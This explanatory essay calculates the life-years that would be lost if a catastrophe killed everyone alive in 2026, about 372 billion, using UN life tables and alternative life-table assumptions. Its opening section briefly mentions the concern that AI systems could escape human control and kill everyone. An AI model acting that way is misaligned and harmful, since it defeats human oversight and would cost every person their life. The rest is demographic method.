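# How many life-years would be lost if an AI catastrophe killed everyone

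## Deaths, life-years and the data needed to convert them

A catastrophe that killed everyone in 2026 would cause about 8.3 billion deaths. A death toll counts each death equally, but younger people would generally lose more years of life than older people. At 2026 death rates, a five-year-old has on average another 71 years to live, and an 85-year-old about six. Measuring the loss in life-years, each equal to one year of one person's life, accounts for this difference. The total is about 370 billion life-years, calculated from the number of people at each age and how much longer people of that age can expect to live.

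Some researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Many who prioritize this risk do so for the sake of future generations, who would never exist. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people (here, people who already exist). Someone who holds this view can't appeal to future generations, and has to weigh reducing the risk against malaria nets and health care, whose benefits health economists usually measure in years of life.

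The number of life-years lost would be the same for any catastrophe that killed everyone, such as an asteroid impact. The calculation assumes ordinary human lifespans, so it excludes the possibility that medicine, with or without AI, would have made people live much longer.

### How a life table works

A life table is a table of death rates by age, together with the survival chances and remaining life expectancy that follow from them. Demographers start with the death rate at each age, m(x): the deaths in a year among people aged x, divided by the number of years that people of that age lived during it. They turn this into a probability, q(x), that someone who has reached birthday x dies before the next one. If deaths fall evenly through the year, then

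q(x) = m(x) / (1 + m(x)/2).

Infants need separate treatment, because so many of their deaths come in the first days and weeks.

Next comes an imaginary group of newborns, who pass through these probabilities one birthday at a time. The number still alive at age x is l(x), and l(x+1) = l(x) × (1 − q(x)). At the world's 2026 rates, 26 of every 1,000 newborns die in their first year, which leaves 974. About three of those die before their second birthday, which leaves 971, and so on until nobody remains. The last step is to add up all the years the group lives after age x, a total that demographers write as T(x), and divide it among the people who got that far:

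e(x) = T(x) / l(x).

Remaining life expectancy at age x is the average number of further years lived by people who have reached that age. The table below condenses the UN's 2026 figures for the whole world, men and women combined, into ten-year age steps.

| Age x | Survivors per 1,000 births, l(x) | Chance of dying in the next ten years | Years the group lives in those ten years | Remaining life expectancy, e(x) |
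|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 4.0% | 9,678 | 73.8 |
| 10 | 960 | 0.8% | 9,560 | 66.8 |
| 20 | 952 | 1.4% | 9,455 | 57.3 |
| 30 | 939 | 1.9% | 9,300 | 48.0 |
| 40 | 921 | 3.3% | 9,060 | 38.8 |
| 50 | 891 | 6.7% | 8,610 | 30.0 |
| 60 | 831 | 14.6% | 7,705 | 21.7 |
| 70 | 710 | 31.0% | 6,000 | 14.5 |
| 80 | 490 | 62.7% | 3,365 | 8.5 |
| 90 | 183 | 92.3% | 985 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 14 | nearly all | 32 | 2.3 |

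Take age 40. The years lived from 40 onwards, which are the entries in the fourth column from that row down, come to 35,757. Divide by the 921 people who reached 40 and the answer is 38.8 more years, so a 40-year-old dies on average at 78.8. (The last column comes from the UN's single-year table. Ten-year steps are too coarse for the very old, whose deaths don't spread evenly over a decade.)

A 40-year-old can expect to live to 78.8, five years longer than life expectancy at birth, which is 73.8. The gap exists because 79 in every 1,000 people die before 40, at an average age of around 15. Those deaths lower the average for newborns but not for people who have already reached 40. Subtracting current age from life expectancy at birth therefore underestimates the years a person has left, and the error grows with age. It gives a 40-year-old 33.8 years instead of 38.8, and gives an 80-year-old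 a negative number, although 80-year-olds live another eight and a half years on average.

For the same reason, e(x) usually falls by less than a year with each year of age. It drops by 9.2 years between ages 30 and 40, but by only four between 80 and 90. But a one-year-old has 74.7 years left on average, almost a year more than a newborn, because they have survived the most dangerous year of childhood.

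These are averages, and individual lifespans vary widely. At current death rates, about 11% of people who are 30 now would die before 60, and nearly 20% would live past 90. This variation doesn't affect a sum over billions of people, because adding up the averages gives the right total.

The group in the table is imaginary. The UN Population Division's *Methodology of the United Nations population estimates and projections* (2024) defines life expectancy at birth as the average for a hypothetical group who face one period's death rates all their lives, which no actual generation does. During the COVID-19 pandemic, world life expectancy at birth fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021, and then recovered. The 2021 figure was calculated as though that year's high death rates would last forever, so the fall did not mean that babies born in 2021 would live shorter lives than those born in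 2019. Similarly, the 2026 table does not include future progress in medicine, so if death rates keep falling, people alive now will live somewhat longer than it implies.

### Where the numbers come from

The usual source for both ages and death rates is the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, the twenty-eighth edition of the UN's population estimates and projections. It draws on 1,910 censuses, 3,189 surveys, and records of births and deaths from 169 countries. It was still the latest edition in October 2026, when the UN Population Division's homepage presented it as the flagship report. Visic, in *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, a website built on the UN data, expects the next revision in July 2027.

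The UN's estimates stop at the beginning of 2024, so all figures for 2026 are projections. This is a minor concern over such a short period. The world had 8.2 billion people and a life expectancy of 73.3 years in 2024, and the 2026 figures differ only slightly.

There is a bit more reason to doubt the death rates. The UN Population Division used recorded deaths or good existing estimates for 120 countries and territories. Records for the other 117 were too sparse, so it used model life tables, which are standard age patterns of mortality that analysts match to whatever they know about deaths among children and, where possible, adults. Even good registers contain misstated ages, which tend to make death rates among the old look lower than they are, so the analysts adjust those rates where they judge it necessary. An error in old-age death rates affects every e(x), because most people live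 into old age, but the proportional effect is largest for people who are already old.

There is also no fully separate set of life tables to check against. The World Health Organization publishes its own, using deaths that its member states report, but for almost all of those states it also relies on the UN's 2024 population estimates.

### Who is alive

In the UN's projection for July 2026, which Visic breaks down by five-year age group, 24.1% of the world's people are under 15 and 10.6% are 65 or over. The largest group is 10-to-14-year-olds, at 689 million. There are fewer children aged 5 to 9 and fewer still under 5, so the world's age distribution is no longer a pyramid that is widest at the bottom.

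It still fits much of Africa, where the median age is 19.5, compared with 43.1 in Europe. Life expectancy at birth is also lower in Africa, at about 65 years compared with 80 in Europe, so using one world life table overstates the average African child's remaining years and understates the average European child's.

The world's population is also getting older. According to UNFPA, the UN's population fund, the share of people aged 65 or over was 5.5% in 1974 and 10.3% in 2024, and the UN projects that it will double again by 2074.

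The published median age of the world's population is 31.1, but the age groups suggest it is closer to 32, because only 47% of people are under 30. The mean age is higher, at about 34.3 if everyone is assumed to be at the middle of their five-year age group. It exceeds the median because many people are further above the median than anyone can be below it. About 880 million people are 65 or older, which is at least 33 years above a median of 32.

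A quick estimate that treats all 8.3 billion people as 32 years old gives each person about two more years of remaining life than one that uses the mean age, which adds roughly 17 billion life-years to the total. Neither shortcut is exact, because remaining life expectancy, e(x), doesn't fall in a straight line with age. The safe method is to use the full age distribution.

### Years lost and health-adjusted years

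In health research, years of life lost (YLL) are the remaining years that a stated life table assigns to a death at a given age. Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues (2025), in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, calculate YLL for each cause by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by a standard life expectancy at that age. Under the world table above, a death at 60 counts as 21.7 YLL. A table with lower death rates would assign more YLL to the same death.

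A disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, is a year of healthy life lost. A DALY total is the YLL plus the years that people live with illness or disability, weighted by severity. A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is a year of healthy life gained. A treatment that gives someone two extra years at half of full health gains them one QALY.

The choice between health-adjusted and unadjusted life-years matters for extinction because not all of the lost years would have been healthy. Worldwide, a newborn can expect roughly 62 years in full health, out of a life expectancy in the low seventies. Unadjusted life-years count a year of severe illness the same as a year of good health. Some analysts also give more weight to years at certain ages, but those weights are value judgments and can't be derived from a life table.

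### Why it is simpler when everyone dies

Whatever the cause of death, the life-years lost are a sum over ages:

life-years lost = Σ D(x) × e(x),

where D(x) is the number of people who die at age x. For most causes D(x) is the hard part. A thousand deaths at age 2 cost about 74,000 life-years and a thousand deaths at 80 cost 8,500, so anyone valuing a health programme has to find out who would have died without it, and in many poor countries nobody registers deaths reliably.

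If everyone dies, the number of deaths at each age is the number of people alive at that age, P(x), so the total life-years lost is Σ P(x) × e(x). This total doesn't depend on how the catastrophe kills people or who dies first, as long as everyone dies within a short time.

Ordinary deaths, by contrast, are concentrated at older ages, because the risk of most diseases climbs steeply with age. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* reports that in France in 1999, the death rate from respiratory disease was 24 times higher at ages 40 to 44, and almost 440 times higher at ages 60 to 64, than at ages 20 to 24. According to Lumen Learning's *Introduction to Understanding Death*, nearly half of the world's 55 million deaths in 2016 were of people aged 70 or over. In 2026 that age group makes up only about 7% of the world's population. The UN Population Division expects more than half of all deaths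 to occur at 80 or later by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995.

Young children are the other group at high risk, though much less so than they used to be. Children under 5 accounted for nearly a quarter of the world's deaths in 1990 and now account for less than a tenth, close to their share of the population (7.7%). In 2023 just under 5 million children died before their fifth birthday, 95% of them in the 126 countries and areas whose populations the UN expects to keep growing until at least 2054, including Nigeria, Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the poorest countries, deaths are therefore concentrated among young children and old people, and a programme that saves young children there gains far more life-years per death averted than one that treats old people.

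The average victim of human extinction would be 34, much younger than the typical person who dies in a rich country and much older than a child who dies of malaria.

The shortcut works only if nobody survives. If a catastrophe killed nine people in ten, the total would again depend on who died. A collapse of food supplies or hospitals might well kill infants and the old at the highest rates, and the average loss per death could then be above or below the average for everyone alive, depending on which group lost more people. The shortcut is also less accurate for a slow catastrophe. Over twenty years, some of today's old people would die of other causes first, and children would be born who are not in the 2026 count.

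## The average number of years people have left

The people alive in mid-2026 have lived about 285 billion years between them. At 2026 death rates they have about 372 billion still to live, which is what they would lose if a catastrophe killed them all. The second figure is the sum Σ P(x) × e(x), the number of people at each age times the remaining life expectancy at that age. Dividing the sum by the number of people gives average remaining years:

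average remaining years = Σ P(x) × e(x) / Σ P(x).

People alive in 2026 have an average of 44.8 years left. This is the loss per death, so it can be compared directly with other causes of death, such as a disease that kills two-year-olds, where the loss is 74 years per death. The average depends on the share of people at each age, not on the size of the population, so if the world had 1% more people of every age, the total loss would be 1% higher and the average would still be 44.8 years.

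### The sum for 2026

The calculation uses two sets of UN figures. Visic gives the number of people in each five-year age group, and GeoRank, a website that publishes the UN's life tables, gives the average age to which people of each current age would live.

For example, the 10-to-14 group covers everyone from their tenth birthday up to their fifteenth, so its midpoint is 12.5. People aged 12 would die at 76.8 on average and people aged 13 at 76.9, so someone aged 12.5 has about 76.85 − 12.5 = 64.35 years left. Multiplying that by the 689 million people in the group gives 44.4 billion life-years. The other rows are calculated the same way.

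| Age group | People (millions) | Share of people | Years left at the middle age | Life-years (billions) | Share of life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 642 | 7.7% | 73.6 | 47.3 | 12.7% |
| 5–9 | 668 | 8.0% | 69.2 | 46.2 | 12.4% |
| 10–14 | 689 | 8.3% | 64.4 | 44.4 | 11.9% |
| 15–19 | 666 | 8.0% | 59.6 | 39.7 | 10.7% |
| 20–24 | 629 | 7.6% | 55.0 | 34.6 | 9.3% |
| 25–29 | 605 | 7.3% | 50.4 | 30.5 | 8.2% |
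| 30–34 | 596 | 7.2% | 45.8 | 27.2 | 7.3% |
| 35–39 | 605 | 7.3% | 41.2 | 24.9 | 6.7% |
| 40–44 | 554 | 6.7% | 36.6 | 20.2 | 5.4% |
| 45–49 | 491 | 5.9% | 32.2 | 15.8 | 4.2% |
| 50–54 | 463 | 5.6% | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.5% |
| 55–59 | 433 | 5.2% | 23.7 | 10.3 | 2.8% |
| 60–64 | 380 | 4.6% | 19.8 | 7.5 | 2.0% |
| 65–69 | 296 | 3.6% | 16.2 | 4.8 | 1.3% |
| 70–74 | 243 | 2.9% | 12.9 | 3.1 | 0.8% |
| 75–79 | 167 | 2.0% | 9.9 | 1.7 | 0.4% |
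| 80–84 | 95 | 1.1% | 7.4 | 0.7 | 0.2% |
| 85–89 | 53 | 0.6% | 5.3 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 90 and over | 26 | 0.3% | 3.5 | 0.1 | under 0.1% |
| **All ages** | **8,301** | **100%** | **44.8 (average)** | **372.0** | **100%** |

Summing over single years of age instead of five-year groups would change the total by well under a billion life-years. Within each group, e(x) falls in almost a straight line, so its value at the group's midpoint is close to the group's average.

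Splitting the sum by sex is a harder test, because women live longer and outnumber men at older ages. According to the UN's separate tables for each sex, women have 46.2 years left on average and men have 43.3. In total, women have 191 billion life-years left and men have 181 billion, even though there are about 40 million fewer women. The combined total is 371.7 billion, so using one table for both sexes overstates the total by only about 0.1%.

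### Who holds the years

People under 20 make up 32% of the world's population and have 48% of the remaining life-years, an average of 66.6 years each. People aged 65 and over make up 10.6% of the population and have 2.9% of the life-years, an average of 12.1 years each. People younger than about 21 have half of all the remaining life-years. The 642 million children under 5 have more years left in total (47 billion) than the 2.2 billion people aged 50 and over (41 billion).

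Because children have more years left, the total is more sensitive to miscounts of children than of old people. If the UN had overcounted children under 5 by 5%, the true total would be about 2.4 billion life-years lower. The same percentage error for people aged 65 and over would change the total by about half a billion life-years, even though they outnumber the under-5s.

People would live about a third of the 372 billion years after turning 65, and most of those people are younger than 65 now. So the total depends a good deal on death rates at older ages and on how much value one gives to those years.

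### How demographers came to measure it

In 1944 Liebmann Hersch, a demographer in Geneva, proposed what he called potential demography, which measures a population by the total years its members have left to live as well as by their number. In 1948 Mentha, in a thesis on causes of death in Switzerland, counted the potential years that deaths had removed. The years lost to an ordinary cause of death are very different from the total years a population has left, but the two would be equal if everyone died.

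Public health researchers rediscovered the second measure in the 1970s. They often simplified it, for example by counting only the years before age 65 or 70. The fair-innings version of the sum uses a similar cut-off.

Interest in the first measure revived with research on ageing. In *Average Remaining Lifetimes Can Increase as Human Populations Age*, Sanderson and Scherbov (2005) pointed out that medical costs, saving and retirement depend on how long people have left as well as on how old they are. They proposed measuring remaining life expectancy at a population's median age. In Germany the median age rose from 34.5 in 1960 to 39.9 in 2000, but remaining life expectancy at the median also rose slightly, from 38.9 to 39.2 years, because death rates had fallen. Japan was ageing too fast for falling death rates to compensate. Sanderson and Scherbov forecast that its median age would rise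 from 41.3 in 2000 to 55.0 in 2040, and that remaining life expectancy at the median would fall from 41.1 to 35.0 years.

Remaining life expectancy at the median age is a median, because about half the population are at ages with more years left and half at ages with fewer. It works as an indicator of ageing, but multiplying it by the number of people doesn't give the total years left. For the world in 2026, the median age is about 32, and remaining life expectancy at that age is 46.2 years. Multiplying that by the population would give 383 billion life-years, which is 11 billion too many.

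Calculating the total number of life-years lost requires the mean number of years people have left. *The coming acceleration of global population ageing* (Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov, 2008) introduced this mean as the "population average remaining years of life", or PARYL. The Austrian Academy of Sciences, whose Vienna Institute of Demography took part in the work, describes it as the average of the remaining life expectancies at every age in one period's life table, weighted by the proportion of the population at each age, which is the formula at the start of this section. The academy presents PARYL as the counterpart of mean age, which averages years since birth instead of years until death.

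A second indicator used alongside PARYL is the proportion of people at ages where remaining life expectancy is 15 years or less. In 2026 this group is everyone aged 70 or over, about 7% of the world's population. An extinction estimate doesn't need this indicator, but it shows how few people are near the end of their expected lives.

### Why subtracting mean age from life expectancy fails

Mean age and PARYL are linked by simple algebra. Someone aged x would die, on average, at age x + e(x). Averaging this over everyone alive gives

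mean expected age at death = mean age + average remaining years,

and therefore

average remaining years = mean expected age at death − mean age.

This is exact for any population, whether it is growing or shrinking. For the world in 2026 it gives 79.1 − 34.3 = 44.8.

Some published estimates subtract the mean age from life expectancy at birth instead of from the mean expected age at death. For 2026 that gives 73.8 − 34.3 = 39.5 years, which is 5.3 years too low. Across the whole population, this understates the loss by 44 billion life-years, or 12% of the total.

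The 5.3-year error has the same cause as the error for a single 40-year-old. Life expectancy at birth counts early deaths that people now alive have already escaped. A child who reaches a first birthday would die at 75.7 on average, so more than a third of the error comes from counting deaths in infancy, which almost everyone alive has already survived. The rest comes from counting deaths in later childhood and adulthood, at ages people have already passed.

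Here are the results of several shortcuts, next to the full sum:

| Method | Years per person | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining life expectancy at the median age, 32 | 46.2 | 383 |
| Full sum over ages | 44.8 | 372 |
| Remaining life expectancy at the mean age, 34.3 | 44.0 | 365 |
| Life expectancy at birth minus the published median age, 31.1 | 42.7 | 354 |
| Life expectancy at birth minus the mean age | 39.5 | 328 |

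Looking up e(x) at the mean age is the best of the shortcuts, but it slightly underestimates the average. Because remaining life expectancy falls more slowly at older ages, the average of e(x) across a population is higher than e(x) at the population's average age (Jensen's inequality). *Historical Addendum to 'Life lived equals life left in stationary populations'* (Goldstein, 2012) gives an example from Sweden's 2008 life table, where the average of e(x) over the table's own population is 41.7 years, but e(x) at that population's mean age is 40.5.

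Subtracting the published median age, 31.1, from life expectancy at birth gives a better estimate of the average years left than subtracting the mean age, but only because two errors partly cancel. The estimate is pushed down because people now alive will die, on average, at an age above life expectancy at birth, and pushed up because their average age is above 31.1.

The size of the subtraction error depends on how widely ages at death vary. Wrigley-Field and Feehan (2021), in *In a Stationary Population, the Average Lifespan of the Living...*, work this out for a population with constant births and death rates. They compare it to a survey about family size. Asking children how many children are in their family gives a higher average than asking parents how many children they have, because a family with six children is counted six times instead of once.

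Lifespans behave the same way when you look at everyone alive on a given day. Someone who lives to 80 is there to be counted for 80 years, and a baby who dies at one month is there for only one month. The people alive at any moment are therefore disproportionately people who will have long lives. In symbols,

average lifespan of the living = e(0) + σ² / e(0),

where σ² is the variance of ages at death in the life table. The two sides of the comparison, e(0) and the average lifespan of the living, match only if everyone dies at the same age.

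Wrigley-Field and Feehan compare two model life tables that both have a life expectancy at birth of 60. In one, ages at death have a standard deviation of 22 years, and the people alive at any time would live to 68 on average. In the other, the standard deviation is 29 years, mainly because more children die, and the people alive would live to 74 on average. For hunter-gatherer societies, with life expectancies at birth between about 21 and 37, the gap between life expectancy at birth and the average age at death of people now alive could be 18 to 35 years. For the United States, it is roughly three to six years for men and two to four for women.

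The error from subtracting mean age from life expectancy at birth has shrunk as fewer children have died. World figures in *Stationary Population Dynamics Reveal a Structural Typology of Global Aging* (Carey and Rao, 2025) imply that in 1970 the mean age was about 26 and people had about 42.6 years left on average. Life expectancy at birth was 56.3, so subtraction would have given about 30 years, roughly 12 too few.

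Between 1970 and 2020, world life expectancy at birth rose by almost 16 years, but the average number of years people had left (PARYL) rose by only 1.6, to 44.2. About half of the difference is due to ageing, since the population's mean age rose by 6.8 years. The other half is because much of the rise in life expectancy came from fewer children dying, which adds less to the remaining years of people who have already grown up.

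### Life lived and life left

People have an average of 44.8 years left, which is more than the world's mean age of 34.3. In a stationary population, the two numbers would be equal. A population is stationary if births and death rates stay constant and nobody migrates, so that its size and age structure never change.

Goldstein (2009) gives a short proof in *Life lived equals life left in stationary populations*, which is easiest to follow with numbers. In a stationary population with 1,000 births a year and the world's 2026 death rates, about 831 people would be aged 60 at any time, because 831 of every 1,000 newborns reach that age. Together they would have lived 831 × 60 = 49,860 years.

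People alive today will also spend a total of 49,860 years at age 60 in the future. The people who will live those years are now younger than 60 and fall into 60 groups, one for each year of birth. Because death rates don't change, 831 people in each group will reach age 60, which gives 60 × 831 = 49,860 years. The two counts match at every other age too, so the total of past years equals the total of future years.

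Written out for whole years of age, with l(x) as the number of people at age x, the argument is

total years left = Σ l(a) × e(a) = Σ (the sum of l(x) over all ages x above a) = Σ x × l(x) = total years lived.

The first and last sums run over everyone alive. The step in the middle regroups the future years by the age at which people will live them, instead of by the age of the person who has them now. (The exact version uses integrals, and the regrouping is a change in the order of integration.)

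There is also a more intuitive way to see it. Pick a random person from a stationary population at a random moment. You are as likely to catch them at one point in their life as at any other, so on average you catch them halfway through. Wrigley-Field and Feehan combine this with their own result. If the living are on average halfway through their lives, then mean age and average remaining years are each half the average lifespan of the living:

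average remaining years = ½ × (e(0) + σ² / e(0)).

Even in a stationary population, the average person has more than half of life expectancy at birth left. At the world's 2026 death rates, the life table gives an average of about 40 years left, while half of life expectancy at birth is 36.9 years.

Vaupel's *Life lived and left* states that in a stationary population, the whole distribution of ages, and not only the average, is identical to the distribution of remaining lifespans. If 2% of people are under three, then 2% have less than three years to live. Vaupel named this Carey's equality, after the biologist James Carey. In *Ageing in the Wild, Residual Demography and Discovery of a Stationary Population Equality*, Carey recounts coming across it while looking for a way to estimate the ages of Mediterranean fruit flies. A wild fly's age is hard to tell, but researchers can easily keep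 captured flies until they die and record how long each one survives. If the population is stationary, the distribution of these survival times is the same as the distribution of the flies' ages at capture.

The French demographer Nicolas Brouard had found the same result independently in the 1980s, and the equality of the averages is much older. Goldstein traces it to actuarial textbooks from around 1900, where it was already routine. In *Symmetries between life lived and left in finite stationary populations*, Villavicencio and Riffe cite work on it outside demography, in reliability engineering, the study of how long machines last.

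The world's population has been growing for centuries, so a larger share of people are near the start of their lives, and a smaller share near the end, than in a stationary population with the same death rates. Goldstein notes that in a population growing at a steady rate, with an unchanging age structure, average remaining years always exceed mean age. In a steadily shrinking population, average remaining years are always below mean age.

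Carey and Rao measure how far the world is from the benchmark by pairing the actual population of 2020 with a stationary one that has the same death rates:

| World, 2020 | Actual population | Stationary population |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Mean age | 32.7 | 39.0 |
| Average remaining years | 44.2 | 39.0 |
| Share aged 65 and over | 9.3% | 18.0% |

In the stationary population, 94.9 million people are aged 50, and the same number have 50 years left. In the actual population, 92.6 million people were aged 50, and 109.9 million had 50 years left.

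In a stationary population, the average person in 2026 would be about 40 years old and have about 40 years left. The actual averages are 34.3 and 44.8. Because the world's population is younger than a stationary one, the loss per person is nearly five years greater. Across 8.3 billion people, this adds about 39 billion life-years to the roughly 333 billion that would otherwise be lost.

The benchmark is also useful for catching mistakes quickly. A population younger than its stationary counterpart should have more years left per person than the counterpart. The world's population is younger, but subtracting its mean age from life expectancy at birth gives 39.5 years for 2026, which is below the stationary figure and so can't be right.

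### An earlier forecast of 42.8 years

Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov forecast in 2008 that people worldwide would have an average of 42.8 years left in 2020. That is two years less than the 2026 figure of 44.8, and using it would lower the total for today's population from 372 billion life-years to 355 billion.

Only a small part of the gap can be due to the six years between the dates. Carey and Rao's figure for 2020 itself is 44.2, which leaves 1.4 years between the forecast and a later estimate for the same year. (Some of the remaining 0.6 may come from rounding ages to whole years, which can move these averages by up to half a year.)

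By the algebra above, a forecast can be too low only if the forecasters expected people to die younger than they now do or the population to be older than it turned out to be. To be 1.4 years too low, a forecast would need a mean age about a year and a half too high, an expected age at death 1.4 years too low, or some of each.

Part of the 1.4-year difference is probably because life expectancy rose faster than the 2008 forecast assumed. World life expectancy at birth rose from 68.1 years in 2005 to 72.6 in 2019, a little over three years per decade. In their 2005 forecasts for Germany, Japan and the United States, Sanderson and Scherbov assumed a rise of two years per decade. If the 2008 forecast used a similar pace for the whole world, which is a guess, it would have put life expectancy in 2020 at about 71.1, below the actual 71.9, which the pandemic had already lowered. That would account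 for around half of the difference. The rest could come from the age structure, or from the UN's later revisions to its estimates of past death rates.

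## How the life table and the date change the total

The total of 372 billion life-years depends on using one 2026 life table for the whole world and on the catastrophe happening in 2026. Other tables based on ordinary human lifespans give about 35 to 55 lost years per person. The date matters just as much if we count only people alive today, because they live through about 8 billion of those life-years each year.

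### One table for the world or one for each country

A pooled world life table overestimates how many years children have left, because most children live in countries with higher death rates than the table implies.

Suppose everyone in countries A and B dies at either 60 or 85. In country A half die at 60, so a child can expect to live to 72.5. In country B only a tenth do, so a child can expect to live to 82.5. Country A has 80 million children and 20 million people turning 60. Country B has 20 million children and 60 million people turning 60.

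A pooled table has a single death rate at 60. Of the 80 million people who reach that age, 16 million die (10 million in A and 6 million in B), so the rate is one-fifth. The table therefore gives children a life expectancy of 80. This is 5.5 years too high, because four-fifths of the children live in A and the true average for all the children is 74.5. The table is exactly right for people turning 60, who live another 20 years on average.

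The error comes from population growth in A, which has 80% of the children but only 25% of the people turning 60. The part of the table used to estimate how long A's children will live therefore mostly reflects deaths in B. If A also had 80% of the people turning 60, the pooled table would give the correct average for the children.

Africa and Europe differ in much the same way. The UN figures for 2026 in INED's *All countries*, a table from France's demographic institute, imply that Africa has 88% of the two continents' births but only 27% of their people aged 65 and over. Weighting each world region's life expectancy by its number of births gives newborns an average of 71.9 years, compared with 73.8 in the pooled table. The true gap must be wider, because the figure for Asia also pools different countries, including Japan and Pakistan.

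The error is smaller for adults, partly because life expectancies differ less at older ages. The *Aging Demographic Data Sheet 2020*, from the research institute IIASA, shows that in 2015 to 2020 people in high-income countries could expect about 17 more years of life at birth than people in low-income countries, but only about seven more at age 65. If the pooled table's error shrinks steadily from two years at birth to zero at 65, it averages 0.9 years across everyone alive. With an allowance for the differences within continents, a reasonable guess is 1 to 1.5 years per person. Using country tables would then lower the total by 8 to 12 billion life-years.

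### Death rates that keep falling

The 2026 world table is a period table, based on one year's death rates. A cohort table follows people born in the same year, combining the death rates they have faced so far with a forecast of later rates. *Geographic footprints of life expectancy inequalities in the state of Geneva, Switzerland* uses Swiss cohort tables because conditions change over a lifetime. A ten-year-old today will turn 70 in 2086, and the 2026 death rate for 70-year-olds is a poor guide to that child's risk.

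In IIASA's data sheet, which uses UN projections from 2019, world life expectancy at birth rises by about 4.5 years between 2015–2020 and 2045–2050, and life expectancy at 65 rises by about two. If death rates at every age fell by 1% a year, the gains would be similar. Starting from the 2026 table, thirty years of this decline would add 4.3 years to life expectancy at birth and a little over two at 65.

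If death rates kept falling at that pace throughout the lives of everyone now alive, a newborn would gain about eight years over the period table, a 30-year-old 4.6 and a 70-year-old less than one. Older people gain less because they have less time to benefit. The average gain across the world's population is about 4.3 years, which raises the average to 49 years and the total to about 407 billion life-years. If death rates fell half as fast, the average gain would be about two years.

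This correction is larger than the one for country tables and goes in the other direction. The two also interact, because the children whose years the pooled table most overstates stand to gain the most from falling death rates. In IIASA's figures, life expectancy at birth rises over the thirty years by about seven years in low-income countries but only about four in high-income countries. With both corrections, the average loss is about 48 years per person and the total is a little under 400 billion life-years.

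### The burden-of-disease reference table

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the harm from every major disease and injury worldwide, uses a third kind of table. It assigns each death the years that someone of that age would have left under nearly the best conditions ever recorded. The *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table*, from IHME, the institute that coordinates the study, uses the lowest death rate observed at each age, in any year, among places with more than 5 million people. These rates can come from different places, so the table may describe a lifespan that no country has reached.

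In the life table quoted in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, a person who dies at 20 loses about 69 years of life and one who dies at 80 loses about 13. In the world's 2026 table, the losses are 57.3 and 8.5 years.

Under the reference table, a 20-year-old would die at about 89 on average and an 80-year-old at about 93. Only 2% of the world's people are 80 or over, and expected age at death rises mostly in old age, so a good estimate of the average for everyone alive is about 89.5. Subtracting the mean age of 34.3 leaves about 55 years per person. That makes the total about 460 billion life-years, nearly a quarter more than with the world table.

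Researchers disagree about when a table like this is appropriate. Von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2020) describe the main options in *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Australia, New Zealand and Turkey have used an aspirational table in their national studies, while Estonia, Austria and Scotland have used national tables based on actual death rates. Using the same aspirational table everywhere makes countries comparable and counts early deaths as a loss even where they are common, but critics call it unrealistic. National tables are closer to how long people would actually have lived, but they assign fewer years to a death in a country where people die young, which is an ethical problem if the results decide who gets help.

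The purpose of a study can determine which life table it uses. *Dutch DALYs, current and future burden of disease in the Netherlands* uses a Dutch table because its results inform Dutch policy and were meant to show what policy could actually gain. Economic evaluations often use local tables too, according to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, a guide to the calculations.

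The number of life-years lost to extinction depends on how long people would have lived if the catastrophe hadn't happened. The reference table assumes the world's best conditions, which most people would not have had, so it overstates the loss. The ethical objection to local tables is also weaker for extinction, because preventing it saves everyone at once and nobody has to choose between saving a child in Chad and a child in Japan.

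The reference table is still useful for comparing an extinction with published disease figures that rely on it, as long as the extinction estimate uses it too. A death at age 2 counts as about 87 years lost under the reference table and 74 under the world table. The average death in an extinction counts as 63% of that child's loss under the reference table and 61% under the world table, so the ratio hardly changes. Mixing the tables would distort it much more. If the child's death counted as 87 years and the average extinction death as 44.8, the ratio would drop to 51%.

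### Years in good health

Healthy life expectancy counts only the equivalent of years in full health. For a newborn, it is about ten years, or around 14%, shorter than total life expectancy.

The share of remaining years spent in ill health is probably higher for people already alive. Ill health is concentrated in later life, so a typical 35-year-old has already lived many of their healthiest years but still has most of their unhealthy ones ahead. If everyone spent 14% of their remaining years in ill health, the average would fall from 44.8 years to about 38.5 healthy years. If everyone still had the full ten years of ill health ahead of them, it would fall to about 35. The true average should lie between the two, for a total of 290 to 320 billion healthy life-years.

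Burden-of-disease studies count every year lost to death as a full year, without this deduction. An extinction estimate would therefore be lower in QALYs than in plain life-years, but not in DALYs.

| Life table or measure | Years per person | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| World period table, 2026 | 44.8 | 372 |
| Separate period tables for each country | 43.3–43.8 | 360–364 |
| World table with death rates falling 1% a year | about 49 | about 407 |
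| Burden-of-disease reference table | about 55 | about 460 |
| World period table, healthy years only | 35–38.5 | 290–320 |

### A catastrophe ten or twenty years from now

Suppose the catastrophe comes t years from now, and only people alive today count. Each of them expects some years of life before the catastrophe and some after it, and would lose only the later ones. Summing over everyone gives

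loss after t years = loss today − years lived in the meantime.

If N(s) is the number of today's people still alive after s years, the years lived in the meantime are the sum of N(s) over the whole period, so

L(t) = L(0) − ∫₀ᵗ N(s) ds.

At 2026 death rates, about 7.62 billion of today's 8.30 billion people would still be alive in 2036. An average of about 7.96 billion would be alive over the decade, so they would live nearly 80 billion life-years in that time. That would leave about 292 billion life-years to be lost if the catastrophe happened in 2036. If it happened in 2046, the 6.78 billion people still alive would lose about 220 billion life-years, and in 2056 the remaining 5.80 billion would lose 157 billion.

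A quick check on the ten-year figure is to assume that nobody dies before 2036. People alive today would then live 83 billion life-years in those ten years, and the loss would be 289 billion. The true loss must be slightly higher, because some people will die before then, so fewer than 83 billion life-years will have been lived.

People alive today have an average of 44.8 years left, and those still alive in 2036 would have an average of 38.4. The average loss per person would fall by only 6.4 years over the decade, rather than ten, because most of the people who die in between are old and had few years left, so their deaths raise the average among the rest.

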